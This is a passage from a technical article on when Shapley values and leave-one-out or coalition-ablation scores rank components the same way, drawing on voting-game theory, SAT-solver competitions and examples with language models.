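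Redundancy doesn't always reverse the rankings. Chen and colleagues train a language model by sampling a group of answers to each problem and crediting each answer for what it adds to the group's variety of correct reasoning. In their value function, M identical correct answers are together worth log(1 + ηM), where η is a positive constant. If no other answer overlaps with them, each has a Shapley value of log(1 + ηM)/M and a leave-one-out score of log(1 + ηM) − log(1 + η(M−1)). With η = 1, four copies get 0.40 each from the Shapley value and 0.22 from leave-one-out, while a correct answer unlike any other gets 0.69 from both. Both scores fall as M grows, so if the correct answers form groups of exact copies that don't overlap with each other, both scores rank members of smaller groups higher. Masking lowers the copies' leave-one-out scores but doesn't change their rank, because every correct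 answer is worth the same alone. In the example of Gourvès and colleagues, by contrast, the redundant features were the stronger ones alone.

### When one solver is enough

Redundancy has a simple form when a coalition succeeds on a problem if any member does. Armstrong (2026), in *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State*, scores coalitions of 18 language models this way on 880 programming problems, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If k models solve a problem, they are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k for that problem. A model's final Shapley value is the average of its values over all the problems.

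Leave-one-out gives a model credit only for problems that no other model solves. Coalition ablation includes each model independently with probability p. If k models solve a problem, each gets credit for it when the other k−1 are excluded, which happens with probability (1−p)^(k−1).

| Models that solve the problem | Score alone | Shapley | Coalition ablation, p = 1/2 | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
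| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 0 |

Suppose model i solves one problem that no other model solves, and model j solves ten problems that four other models also solve. Model j ranks first by Shapley value, with a total credit of 2 to i's 1. The order reverses under leave-one-out, where i's total is 1 and j's is 0. Problems that both i and j solve never affect their order, since both get the same credit for them.

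In Armstrong's data, the Shapley ranking has a Kendall's tau of 0.980 with the ranking by pass rate, the score each model gets alone. Pass rates run from 6.8 to 80.0 percent, and a strong model that solves nearly everything a weak one solves will rank above it on both measures. The two rankings can differ much more when solvers have different strengths. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) applies almost the same value function to competitions between SAT solvers, programs that look for an assignment of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. It adds a small bonus for speed, which can never outweigh one more solved problem. In the 2013 application track, a solver called minipure ranked third from last by standalone score but second by Shapley value.

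Their figures for the crafted track of 2014, which had 33 solvers and 300 problems, include a clear reversal:

| Solver | Score alone | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparrowToRiss | 206.01 | 12.54 | 0.00001 |
| glueSplit_clasp | 208.02 | 11.89 | 2.0001 |
| BFS.Glucose_mem_32_70 | 134.01 | 7.21 | 2.0001 |
| Riss | 172.01 | 6.92 | 0 |
| Riss.1 | 172.01 | 6.92 | 0 |

SparrowToRiss has the highest Shapley value in the track, although every problem it solved had at least one other solver. Many of those problems had few other solvers, so its share of the credit for them was large. glueSplit_clasp solved two problems that no other solver could, so it has by far the highest leave-one-out score. Most solvers in the track have a leave-one-out score at or near zero, and speed alone decides their order.

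The random track of the same year had ten solvers. The published scores imply that the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings order 10 of the 45 pairs differently, for a tau of 0.56. The speed bonus alone caused one of these reversals, between BalancedZ and CSCCSat2014. Each solved two problems that no other solver did. BalancedZ had the higher Shapley value, but CSCCSat2014 ranked higher on leave-one-out because it saved slightly more time on the shared problems.

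Fréchette and colleagues recommend the Shapley value for judging such competitions, because leave-one-out would give an essential solver no credit if someone entered it twice. That argument is convincing for exact copies, but they go too far when they infer from the positive Shapley values of Riss and Riss.1 that a portfolio should include at least one of the two. Under this value function, every solver that solves anything has a positive Shapley value, even if the other 31 solvers cover all of its problems. Removing both versions together would show whether the portfolio needs one of them.

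### Synergy

Suppose a model has three components, a, b and c. Component c adds 0.4 to any coalition, while a and b add nothing separately and 0.6 together. The only non-zero terms are then m({c}) = 0.4 and m({a, b}) = 0.6.

| Component | Alone | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| b | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Component c ranks first by Shapley value and last by leave-one-out. Coalition ablation scores a and b at 0.6p each, where p is the keep-probability, so they rank above c when p exceeds 2/3.

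The Shapley order correctly identifies c as the best single component to keep, but it is a poor guide to pruning here. Removing a, which it ranks joint last, lowers performance by 0.6, while removing c lowers it by 0.4, the smallest drop for any single component, as leave-one-out correctly shows.

Suppose r components are worth x together but nothing unless all are present, and another component always adds y. Each member of the group has a Shapley value of x/r and a leave-one-out score of x, while the independent component scores y on both. The rankings reverse when x is more than y but less than r·y. With ten attention heads that work only as a group, this happens when the group is worth between one and ten times as much as the independent head.

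The Shapley value divides each interaction term among its members. Dividing a positive term (synergy) lowers their Shapley values relative to their leave-one-out scores, and dividing a negative term (redundancy) raises them. This is why the Shapley value favours the redundant features in one example and the independent component in the other.

### Interactions of one size, or in pairs only

Even with interactions, the two rankings are identical if every non-zero term involves the same number of components, r. Each leave-one-out score is then r times the Shapley value, so the order is the same whether components are ranked by signed score or by magnitude. An additive value function is the case r = 1. An example of r = 2 is a network in which each link's weight counts only if both of its ends are present. A node's leave-one-out score is the total weight of its links, and its Shapley value is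 half of that. The synergy example has only two terms but fails the condition, because one term involves one component and the other involves two.

The two rankings order a pair of components i and j the same way if at most one of the D_r differs from zero. Interactions of other sizes may exist, as long as they contribute equally to i and j.

If no interaction involves more than two components, the Shapley value is the plain mean of two scores that are easy to measure. The component-alone score of i, v({i}) − v(empty set), contains only m({i}). The leave-one-out score contains m({i}) and all of i's pair terms in full, and the Shapley value contains m({i}) and half of each pair term. Therefore

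φ_i = (component-alone score of i + leave-one-out score of i) / 2

Computing this for all n components takes 2n + 2 evaluations of v, instead of 2ⁿ. The Shapley and leave-one-out rankings then order two components differently exactly when their component-alone scores differ in the opposite direction from their leave-one-out scores, and by a larger margin. In the synergy example, c's component-alone score is 0.4 higher than a's and its leave-one-out score is 0.2 lower, so c ranks above a by Shapley value.

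Terms with three or more members make the formula inexact, but they don't always change the ranking. In the example of Gourvès and colleagues, the means are 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, and the Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4. The triple term shifts all three by 0.5, so the order stays the same. With four or more components, a triple can include i but not j, so the order can change.

### Variance explained

One widely used value function rules out negative interactions when the inputs are independent. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) defines v(S) as the variance in a function's output that the inputs in S explain. With independent inputs, the total variance splits into one component for each set of inputs. These components are the interaction terms m(S), and they cannot be negative because they are variances.

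Engineers often rank the inputs of a simulation by Sobol' indices. The first-order index of an input is the variance it explains alone, m({i}). The total index is the variance left unexplained when all the other inputs are known, which is the leave-one-out score. Since no term is negative, dividing the terms by their sizes gives something in between:

first-order index of i ≤ φ_i ≤ total index of i

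So when the first-order index of i is larger than the total index of j, their intervals do not overlap and both rankings put i first. If the intervals overlap, the rankings can disagree. For example, let the function be √0.4·c + √0.6·a·b, where a, b and c are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its variance components are 0.4 and 0.6, as in the synergy example. The interval for c is the single point 0.4, which lies inside the interval for a, from 0 to 0.6, and the two rankings again put a and c in opposite orders.

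Negative terms return when inputs are dependent, because correlated inputs explain some of the same variance. In an example from Owen and Prieur, the function equals x₁, which has variance 1 and correlation ρ with a second input, x₂. The Shapley value of x₂ is ρ²/2, even though the function does not use x₂. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that such credit for irrelevant variables undermines the use of Shapley values in feature selection. Owen and Prieur find the credit reasonable in the limiting case, where each input determines the other and the function can be written equally well in terms of either. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that correlation distorts both Shapley and leave-one-out scores.

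An example with three inputs shows both distortions at once. Let x₁ and x₃ be independent normal variables with variance 1, let x₂ be their sum, and let the function equal x₃. Any two of the inputs then determine the output exactly.

| Input | Alone | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 7/12 | 0 |

The Shapley value of x₁ does not lie between its other two scores. It comes entirely from the order x₂, x₁, x₃, in which adding x₁ lets the model subtract the noise. Leave-one-out gives all three inputs a score of zero, including x₃, which is the output itself.

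## What must hold when one component is swapped for another?

Shapley and ablation scores can put two components in opposite orders only if the gap between them changes sign from one coalition to another. A pair is therefore safe if swapping one component for the other never helps in one coalition and hurts in another. Component i is at least as desirable as component j if

v(S∪{i}) ≥ v(S∪{j}) for every coalition S that contains neither,

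so that none of the 2ⁿ⁻² sibling gaps between them is negative. Every semivalue then scores i at least as high as j. This covers the Shapley and Banzhaf values, coalition ablation at any keep-probability, and leave-one-out.

By the earlier identity, each coalition S of size k adds (q_k + q_(k+1)) times its sibling gap to the difference between the two scores, where q_k is the semivalue's weight for a coalition of size k. No weight or gap is negative, so the difference cannot be negative. *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games* adds a strict version for regular semivalues, whose weights are all positive, so a single positive gap puts i strictly ahead. Leave-one-out is not regular, and it can tie the two components even when most gaps are positive.

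The condition is demanding because the two components must compare the same way whichever other components are present. In the earlier example with two correlated features, replacing feature 1 with feature 2 raises the value from 0 to 7 when no other feature is present, but lowers it from 10 to 7 when feature 3 is present. So neither feature is at least as desirable as the other.

A value function is often an average over many tasks. If i is at least as desirable as j on every task, it is also at least as desirable on average, because averaging gaps that are all zero or positive gives a gap that is zero or positive. But two components that are comparable on every task may not be comparable on average. In the earlier example, model i alone solves one problem, and model j solves ten that four others also solve. On any single problem, one of the two is at least as desirable as the other. Over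 all eleven, j is ahead by 9 problems when no other model is present, but i is ahead by 1 when all the others are present.

### Isbell's relation and its other names

John Isbell introduced the desirability relation for voting games in 1958. Freixas and Pons (2010), in *Hierarchies achievable in simple games*, attribute to him the definition that voter i is at least as desirable as voter j if i can replace j in any winning coalition without making it lose. According to Béal, Rémila and Solal (2017), in *Coalitional desirability and the equal division value*, Maschler and Peleg (1966) turned this relation into a requirement on scores for general value functions. A component at least as desirable as another must not receive a lower score. Other authors call this requirement local monotonicity or fair treatment.

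Some reasonable-looking scores don't meet this requirement. *Ordinal equivalence of power indices* (Freixas, 2011) lists several voting indices that can contradict desirability, including Holler's, which depends on how many minimal winning coalitions a voter belongs to. A winning coalition is minimal if it loses when any member leaves. Suppose two voters have weight 2, five have weight 1, and a coalition needs a total weight of 4 to win. A voter of weight 2 can replace one of weight 1 in any winning coalition without making it lose, yet the heavier voter belongs to 11 minimal winning coalitions and the lighter one to 12. Ranking model components by how often they appear in minimal working subsets can contradict desirability in the same way.

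The requirement also does not extend from single components to groups. Suppose each of three identical components is worth 2 alone, any pair is worth 1, and all three together are worth 3. One component alone is worth more than the other two together, but by symmetry each has a Shapley value of 1, so the pair's total is twice the single component's. Béal and colleagues prove that with three or more components, no scoring method whose scores add up to v(N) can satisfy the group version for all value functions.

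Roth's responsiveness, from his 1985 work on college admissions, is a stronger condition than desirability. It requires that i be worth at least as much as j alone exactly when adding i to any coalition containing neither gives at least as much value as adding j. The gaps between a pair must then be all positive, all negative or all zero, so Shapley and leave-one-out scores rank every pair the same way, including ties. Both rankings also match the order of the components' values alone. *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games* proves that every regular semivalue still ranks components by their values alone under a milder version, which allows a component that is worth more alone to tie with the other in larger coalitions.

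Responsiveness suits components that work mostly independently. It is too strict for voting games and for any system that needs several parts to function. If no component achieves anything alone, all components have the same individual value, so responsiveness holds only if they are interchangeable in every combination.

### Swap robustness

Game theorists call a game complete, or linear, if any two players can be compared by desirability. A voting game is complete exactly when it is swap robust, a property Taylor and Zwicker introduced in 1993. In a swap robust game, two winning coalitions cannot both become losing by trading one member each.

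The two properties are the same. Suppose that i and j are not comparable. Then some coalition S wins with i and loses with j, and some coalition T wins with j and loses with i. Exchanging i and j between the winning coalitions S∪{i} and T∪{j} produces S∪{j} and T∪{i}, which both lose. Conversely, if exchanging i and j turns two winning coalitions into losing ones, then removing i and j from those coalitions gives such an S and T, so i and j are not comparable.

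Every weighted voting game is swap robust, because a heavier voter can always replace a lighter one. Such a game is a simple case of a monotonically transformed sum, in which the value depends only on the total weight present. The converse is false. Freixas and Pons note that some complete games have no equivalent system of weights, but that this happens only with six or more voters.

Almost all real voting systems are complete, according to Freixas's 2011 survey, but the United States federal system is an exception. Whether a senator or a representative is the more useful addition depends on which chamber is one vote short. A machine-learning pipeline with two stages has the same structure if each stage needs a minimum number of working components. Its components are usually not comparable across stages, even if they are interchangeable within a stage.

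### From weighted votes to general value functions

The first results on agreement compared two scores in voting games, the Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to voting. Tomiyama (1987), in *On Ordinal Equivalence of Power Indices in Simple Games*, proved that the two rank voters identically in every weighted majority game and in every voting game with at most five members. The guarantee for up to five members holds only for yes-or-no values, and with graded values the two scores can disagree on as few as four components. For example, if the average gaps d_0, d_1 and d_2 are 3, −2 and 0, the Shapley difference is 1/3 and the Banzhaf difference is −1/4.

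Diffo Lambo and Moulen (2002), in *Ordinal equivalence of power notions in voting games*, extended the first of Tomiyama's results by proving that the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf orders both coincide with the desirability order if and only if the game is swap robust. The Shapley–Shubik order compares every pair of voters, so the desirability order can coincide with it only if it also compares every pair. The theorem does not imply that the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf orders differ from each other in games that are not swap robust.

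In fact they often agree there. Freixas and Pons classified the voting games with five voters, counting games that differ only in the voters' names as one. They found 117 complete games and another 85 that are not complete, and the two indices rank the voters identically in all of them. (The total should be 208 rather than 202, going by the known number of yes-or-no functions of five variables that never switch from yes to no when a member is added. The classification therefore appears to miss six games, which Tomiyama's theorem covers in any case.)

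*On ordinal equivalence of power measures given by regular semivalues* (Carreras and Freixas, 2008) extended the result from the two indices to all regular semivalues, and from complete voting games to a larger class. Freixas then moved from voting games to numerical value functions in the work that supplied the eight-voter and ten-voter examples above. *On the ordinal equivalence of the Johnston, Banzhaf and Shapley power indices* (Freixas, Marciniak and Pons, 2012) added the Johnston index, which splits the credit for each winning coalition among its critical members. This index is not a semivalue, because a coalition's weight depends on how many of its members are critical, not only on its size.

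### Three weaker conditions

Freixas defines three classes of value functions, each containing the one before it and all containing the complete games. The first class uses c_i(k), the sum of component i's marginal contributions to all coalitions of size k. The second uses g(p), the difference between the coalition-ablation scores of components i and j when each other component stays with probability p.

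| Class | Condition on every pair i, j | Equivalent to identical rankings by |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly complete | One of the two has at least as large a c(k) at every size k | All regular semivalues |
| Semicoherent | g(p) is positive for all 0 < p < 1, negative for all of them, or zero for all of them | Coalition ablation at every p strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Coherent | The Shapley and Banzhaf differences have the same sign | The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and every weighted mean of the two |

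The right-hand column is Freixas's theorem. In the first row, the difference between the values a semivalue gives i and j is the sum of q_k · [c_i(k) − c_j(k)] over all sizes k, so it can't be negative if no bracket is. If i leads at one size and j at another, a regular semivalue with nearly all its weight on the first size ranks i higher, while one with nearly all its weight on the second ranks j higher.

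Every weakly complete game is semicoherent, because coalition ablation at any p strictly between 0 and 1 is a regular semivalue. Every semicoherent game is coherent, because g keeps the same sign throughout, and both the Banzhaf difference, g(1/2), and the Shapley difference, the area under g, have that sign. Freixas states these results for value functions in which adding a player never lowers the value, but the proofs do not use that restriction. The proofs treat each pair of components separately, so a single pair can meet a condition that the whole game fails.

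Weak completeness is more forgiving than it looks. Let G_k be the sum of the sibling gaps at size k, so that G_k = C(n−2, k) · d_k. A coalition of size k that i joins either lacks j or contains j and k−1 others. Comparing i with j in both cases gives

c_i(k) − c_j(k) = G_(k−1) + G_k

with G_(−1) and G_(n−1) counted as zero. Only the sums of neighbouring G's have to be non-negative, so a negative gap at one size does no harm if the gaps at the sizes on either side are large enough. The following example has four components, i, j, a and b.

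| S | empty | a | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S∪{i}) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| v(S∪{j}) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Gap | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The summed gaps are 1, −1 and 1 at sizes 0, 1 and 2, and the average gap d_1 is −1/2. Component i is not at least as desirable as j, because j is better when paired with a. Yet c_i(k) − c_j(k) is 1, 0, 0 and 1 at sizes 0 to 3, so every semivalue ranks i at least as high as j, and every regular semivalue ranks i strictly higher.

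No semivalue can use the negative d_1 to reverse the ranking of i and j, because none can put all its weight on d_1. Each component can join coalitions with or without the other, so weight on coalitions of size 1 also falls on the gap at size 0, and weight on coalitions of size 2 also falls on the gap at size 2. With four components, d_1 can receive at most two thirds of the total weight. When it does, the remaining third falls on gaps of 1, and i and j tie.

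Making the middle gap more negative moves the pair through the other cases. The table keeps the summed gaps at sizes 0 and 2 equal to 1.

| G_1 | Shapley difference | Banzhaf difference | Leave-one-out difference | Strongest condition the pair meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | Weakly complete |
| −1.5 | 0.42 | 0.125 | 1 | Semicoherent |
| −2.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 1 | None |
| −5 | −0.17 | −0.75 | 1 | Coherent |

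In the last row, the Shapley and Banzhaf values agree with each other again, but both now contradict leave-one-out.

Freixas's own examples show that the classes differ even in voting games. The ten-voter game divides the voters into blocks of three, two and five. A coalition wins if it contains any of the following:

- all three voters of the first block
- both voters of the second block and two of the third
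- two voters of the first block and three of the third
- two voters of the first block, one of the second and two of the third
- one voter of the first block and all five of the third

These rules produce 104 minimal winning coalitions. The next table shows how many losing coalitions of each size become winning when a given voter joins.

| Voters | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 | Total | Shapley value |
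|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | 7 | 81 | 56 | 22 | 167 | 0.146 |
| 4–5 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 35 | 16 | 131 | 0.114 |
| 6–10 | 0 | 4 | 54 | 15 | 6 | 79 | 0.067 |

(Freixas prints 6 instead of 4 for the last block at size 3, and a total of 81. A recount gives 4, and only with that number do the ten Shapley values add up to 1. The correction does not affect the argument.)

Voter 4 leads voter 1 at size 3 and trails at every other size in the table, so the game is not weakly complete, but it is semicoherent. As shown earlier, g(p) for these two voters is positive at every removal rate with 0 < p < 1, so voter 1 ranks above voter 4 at all of those rates. Only an unusual regular semivalue ranks voter 4 above voter 1, such as one that gives 55 percent of its weight to coalitions of size 3 and splits the rest equally among the other nine sizes. The difference between weakly complete and semicoherent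 games matters little in practice when comparing Shapley values with ablation scores.

The difference between semicoherent and coherent games can affect the results of an ablation experiment. The eight-voter game is coherent, because its Shapley and Banzhaf rankings match, but not semicoherent, because coalition ablation at p = 1/4 reverses voters 1 and 4. An experimenter who removes three quarters of the components would therefore get a different order from one who removes half, and comparing the Shapley and Banzhaf values, the two common regular semivalues, would not reveal this.

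### Why leave-one-out ties

Freixas's theorem does not cover leave-one-out, which is not a regular semivalue, but the same conditions limit how leave-one-out can rank two components. The leave-one-out difference is g(1), the end point of the curve. If g is positive for every p below 1, g(1) must be positive or zero because g is continuous. So in weakly complete and semicoherent games, leave-one-out never reverses the Shapley value's ranking of two components, but it may tie them.

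The two largest sibling sets for components i and j are N without j and N without i. If their values differ, leave-one-out separates i and j, and in a semicoherent game it must rank them in the same order as the Shapley value. In such a game, the two rankings therefore agree in full exactly when v(N without i) and v(N without j) differ for every pair that the Shapley value separates.

Voting games are the worst case for ties because a voter's leave-one-out score can only be 1 or 0. It is 1 if the voter has a veto, meaning that all the others together lose, and 0 otherwise. Freixas's example in the 2011 survey has the same form as a question-answering system that needs its router (the part that passes each question on) and either one strong retriever or any two of three weak ones.

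| Component | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 0.65 | 1 |
| Strong retriever | 0.15 | 0 |
| Each weak retriever | 0.067 | 0 |

The strong retriever can replace a weak one in any coalition, and it forms a working system with just the router, which no weak retriever can do. So every regular semivalue ranks it above the weak ones. Leave-one-out ties all four retrievers, because the system still works when any one of them is removed. In the ten-voter game, nobody has a veto, so leave-one-out ties all ten voters, although the Shapley value sorts them into three groups.

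Such ties can hide many differences in Shapley rank. Freixas and Pons show that any ranking of six or more voters, with or without ties, is the Shapley order of some weakly complete voting game. Four of the five-voter games they list give every voter a different rank. Leave-one-out can sort voters into at most two groups, those with a veto and those without. With five voters, it separates at most 6 of the 10 pairs, which happens when two or three voters have a veto.

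Averaging over many questions makes exact ties rarer. A component's leave-one-out score is then the share of questions on which the system succeeds with all its components but fails without that one. Components that are rarely indispensable still have scores close to zero, so a small amount of noise can change their order. If the value function is known to be semicoherent, a clear difference between two components' leave-one-out scores is reliable evidence of their Shapley order, but a tie is not evidence that they contribute equally.

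Coherence does not guarantee agreement with the leave-one-out ranking. Every three-component game is coherent, including game w, whose leave-one-out ranking is fully reversed. A match between the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings is therefore no evidence that either matches leave-one-out.

### Agreement without a guarantee

All of these conditions are stronger than agreement between just the Shapley value and leave-one-out. In the variant of game w with w(ac) = 9, both scores rank a above b, even though neither component is at least as desirable as the other and their order under coalition ablation flips at p = 0.4.

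Coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings to agree. An example with four components and average gaps of 2, −3 and 2 shows that it is not necessary. The Shapley difference is 1/3 and the leave-one-out difference is 2, so these two scores agree, but the Banzhaf difference is −1/2. The exact condition is still that the average of all the d_k and the last d_k have the same sign.

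An agreement that meets only this exact condition can be fragile, as another result of Diffo Lambo and Moulen helps to show. They show that when a new voter with a veto joins a voting game, the desirability order of the existing voters never changes, and in swap-robust games their Shapley order does not change either. The same reasoning applies to general value functions. Suppose a new component z is essential, so that every coalition without z has value zero and every coalition with z has the value it had before z was added. A sibling gap then keeps its old value if S contains z and becomes zero if it does not, so no gap changes sign.

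Adding essential components can change the Shapley order of two original components if desirability does not hold between them. With m essential components added, the Shapley difference between the two is the integral of p^m · g(p) from 0 to 1, because when a component arrives at time p, all m essential components are already present with probability p^m. The factor p^m shifts weight towards p = 1, which corresponds to leave-one-out ablation.

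| Essential components added | Shapley value of a minus that of b | Shapley order | Leave-one-out order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 | c, b, a | a, b, c |
| 1 | 0 | all three tie | a, b, c |
| 2 | 1/12 | a, b, c | a, b, c |

The analyst has changed only which components are ranked alongside a, b and c. Most systems have parts that nothing works without, such as a language model's embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. If the components are not comparable by desirability, the choice between ranking such parts and treating them as fixed can determine whether the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings of the other components agree.

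## Is it enough that adding a component never lowers the value?

A value function is monotone if adding a component to a coalition never lowers the coalition's value. Monotonicity is not enough to make the two rankings agree, because game w, the earlier example of a full reversal, is monotone. Readers might still suspect that it helps, because research on voting power usually assumes it, as *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) notes.

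### A bonus for every component

Adding c|S| to the value v(S) of every coalition S raises every marginal contribution by c. The new function is monotone if no component ever lowers the original value by more than c. Semivalues average marginal contributions, so they also rise by c for every component. Shapley values, leave-one-out scores and coalition ablation therefore all keep the same rankings.

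Any pattern of agreement, ties and reversals that some value function produces therefore also occurs under a monotone one. Conversely, subtracting a fixed running cost per agent from a team's success rate can turn a monotone value function into one where weak agents lower the value, but it doesn't change either signed ranking.

The bonus has to be the same for every component. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use a similar step on the model itself. They add a linear function that is steep enough to make the output non-decreasing in every feature. This raises both scores of a feature by the same amount, but the amount depends on the feature's own value, so it can change the rankings. (Their proof subtracts the linear function again afterwards, so this does no harm there.)

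Diminishing returns aren't enough either. A value function is submodular if a component never contributes more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, and supermodular if it never contributes less. *Algorithms for Approximate Minimization of the Difference Between Submodular Functions, with Applications* (Iyer and Bilmes, 2012) shows that adding a large enough multiple of √|S| makes any set function submodular. Other functions of |S| whose increments shrink as |S| grows also work, and functions whose increments grow can make v supermodular.

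Suppose we add h(|S|) to the value of every coalition S. The coalitions S∪{i} and S∪{j} have the same size, so every sibling gap stays the same. Each Shapley value rises by [h(n) − h(0)]/n, and each leave-one-out score rises by h(n) − h(n−1). The table shows this for game w. The submodular version adds 5, 6 and 6 to coalitions of one, two and three members, and the supermodular version adds 0, 2 and 9.

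| Version | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc | Shapley (a, b, c) | Leave-one-out (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game w | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Submodular | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Supermodular | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 18 | 5.5, 6, 6.5 | 10, 9, 8 |

All three versions are monotone, and all three have fully reversed rankings.

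### An exception for yes-or-no values

The bonus argument doesn't cover value functions that only take the values 0 and 1, because the bonus produces other numbers. For these functions, monotonicity does rule out strict reversals.

Suppose leave-one-out ranks i above j. Monotonicity excludes marginal contributions of −1, leaving only 0 and 1, so i scores 1 and j scores 0. The full set therefore succeeds but fails without i, and by monotonicity every smaller coalition without i also fails. So S∪{j} fails for every S that contains neither component, and S∪{i} can't do worse. Component i is thus at least as desirable as j, and the largest sibling gap is positive, so the Shapley value also ranks i strictly above j. Ties remain possible, as in the earlier voting games.

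If adding a component can lower the value, the two methods can rank a pair of components in opposite orders with only four components, i, j, a and b. Suppose a coalition has value 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Coalitions of one or two members succeed exactly when they contain j but not i, while {i, a, b} succeeds and {j, a, b} fails. When i replaces j alongside zero, one or two of the other components, the value changes on average by −1, −1 and 1. The Shapley value ranks j above i because it weights these three averages equally, while leave-one-out ranks i above j because it uses only the last.

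The exception holds for a single question, but not necessarily for an average over questions. In the earlier example of two models and eleven problems, the totals produce a strict reversal even though no single problem does.

### Signed scores and magnitudes

Monotonicity does matter for rankings by magnitude, because it rules out negative scores and so makes these rankings match the signed ones. Without it, the Shapley and ablation rankings by magnitude can be opposite even with two components, as an earlier example showed, but a bonus can remove the reversal. Let v(1) = 1, v(2) = −0.2 and v(12) = 0.1, with v(empty set) = 0.

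| Component | Shapley | Leave-one-out | Shapley with a bonus of 0.9 | Leave-one-out with a bonus of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.55 | −0.9 | 0.35 | 0 |

Component 1 comes first in both signed rankings. When components are ranked by magnitude, it still comes first under Shapley values, but component 2 comes first under leave-one-out. Adding a bonus of 0.9 per component makes the value function monotone and removes the disagreement. Magnitude rankings, unlike signed rankings, therefore depend on where the zero point for contributions is set.

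Training data often contain harmful components, such as mislabelled examples, which can lower a model's accuracy. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* replaces monotonicity with the weaker assumption that, for a single validation example, each training example either never hurts or never helps the model classify it correctly, whatever other data are present. Under this assumption, a component's Shapley value and leave-one-out score cannot have opposite signs. The paper reports that violations of the assumption were rare.

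Even if each component's contributions always have the same sign, the two methods can rank components differently by magnitude. In the two-component example, component 1 contributes 1 alone and 0.3 when added to component 2, while component 2 contributes −0.2 alone and −0.9 when added to component 1. Component 1 therefore has the larger Shapley value in magnitude (0.65 against 0.55) but the smaller ablation effect (0.3 against 0.9).

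Monotonicity is also a stronger condition than magnitude rankings need. A component can lower the value of some coalitions and still have positive average scores. If all the Shapley values and leave-one-out scores are non-negative, ranking by magnitude instead of signed score changes neither order.

### Diminishing returns with limited curvature

Monotonicity and submodularity together give a guarantee if contributions don't fall too far as coalitions grow. The measure of this fall is the curvature κ. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, use it to estimate Shapley values from data on random coalitions. With v(empty set) = 0 and every component worth something alone,

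κ = 1 − min over i of [leave-one-out score of i / v({i})]

If κ = 0, each component contributes a fixed amount regardless of which coalition it joins, and if κ = 1, at least one component adds nothing when it joins all the others.

Under submodularity, a component's largest contribution is the one it makes alone and its smallest is its leave-one-out score. The Shapley value lies between them, and the definition of κ limits how far apart they can be:

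(1−κ) · φ_i ≤ (1−κ) · v({i}) ≤ leave-one-out score of i ≤ φ_i

Suppose (1−κ) · φ_i > φ_j. The leave-one-out score of i is at least (1−κ) · φ_i, and that of j is at most φ_j, so i also ranks above j on leave-one-out. A similar test works for an experimenter who has only leave-one-out scores. If (1−κ) times i's score exceeds j's score, i has the higher Shapley value.

With κ = 0.3, a component whose Shapley value is 10 has a leave-one-out score between 7 and 10, so it ranks above every component whose Shapley value is below 7 on both measures. Suppose components i and k are worth 10 each alone and 17 together, and component j adds a fixed amount y to any coalition. Then i and k each have a Shapley value of 8.5 and a leave-one-out score of 7, and κ is 0.3. The guarantee that i ranks above j on both measures applies when y is below 0.7 · 8.5 = 5.95.

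| y | Does the guarantee apply? | Shapley order | Leave-one-out order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | i above j | i above j |
| 6.5 | no | i above j | i above j |
| 8 | no | i above j | j above i |

No factor larger than 1−κ is safe in general. If n−2 components worth 10 each replace k, and the loss of 3 points occurs only when i and all of them are present, the Shapley value of i is 10 − 3/(n−1), while its leave-one-out score stays at 7. With 1,000 components, the two rankings put i and j in opposite orders for any y between 7 and 9.997.

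The test needs monotonicity only because it uses ratios. A version that uses differences needs only submodularity. In that version, component i stays ahead of j on leave-one-out if φ_i − φ_j is larger than the difference between i's contribution alone and its leave-one-out score. In the example, this condition holds for values of y below 5.5. Adding a bonus of c for each component doesn't affect the difference test, but it changes κ and so can change the result of the ratio test.

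The same factor applies to coalition ablation that removes each component with probability one half. In their proof, Balkanski and colleagues bound the ratio between Shapley and Banzhaf values when there are many components. With κ = 0.3, each Banzhaf value lies between about 0.82 and 1.18 times the Shapley value. The ratio of these bounds is again 0.7, so a component whose Shapley value is 10 still ranks above any component whose Shapley value is below 7, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows.

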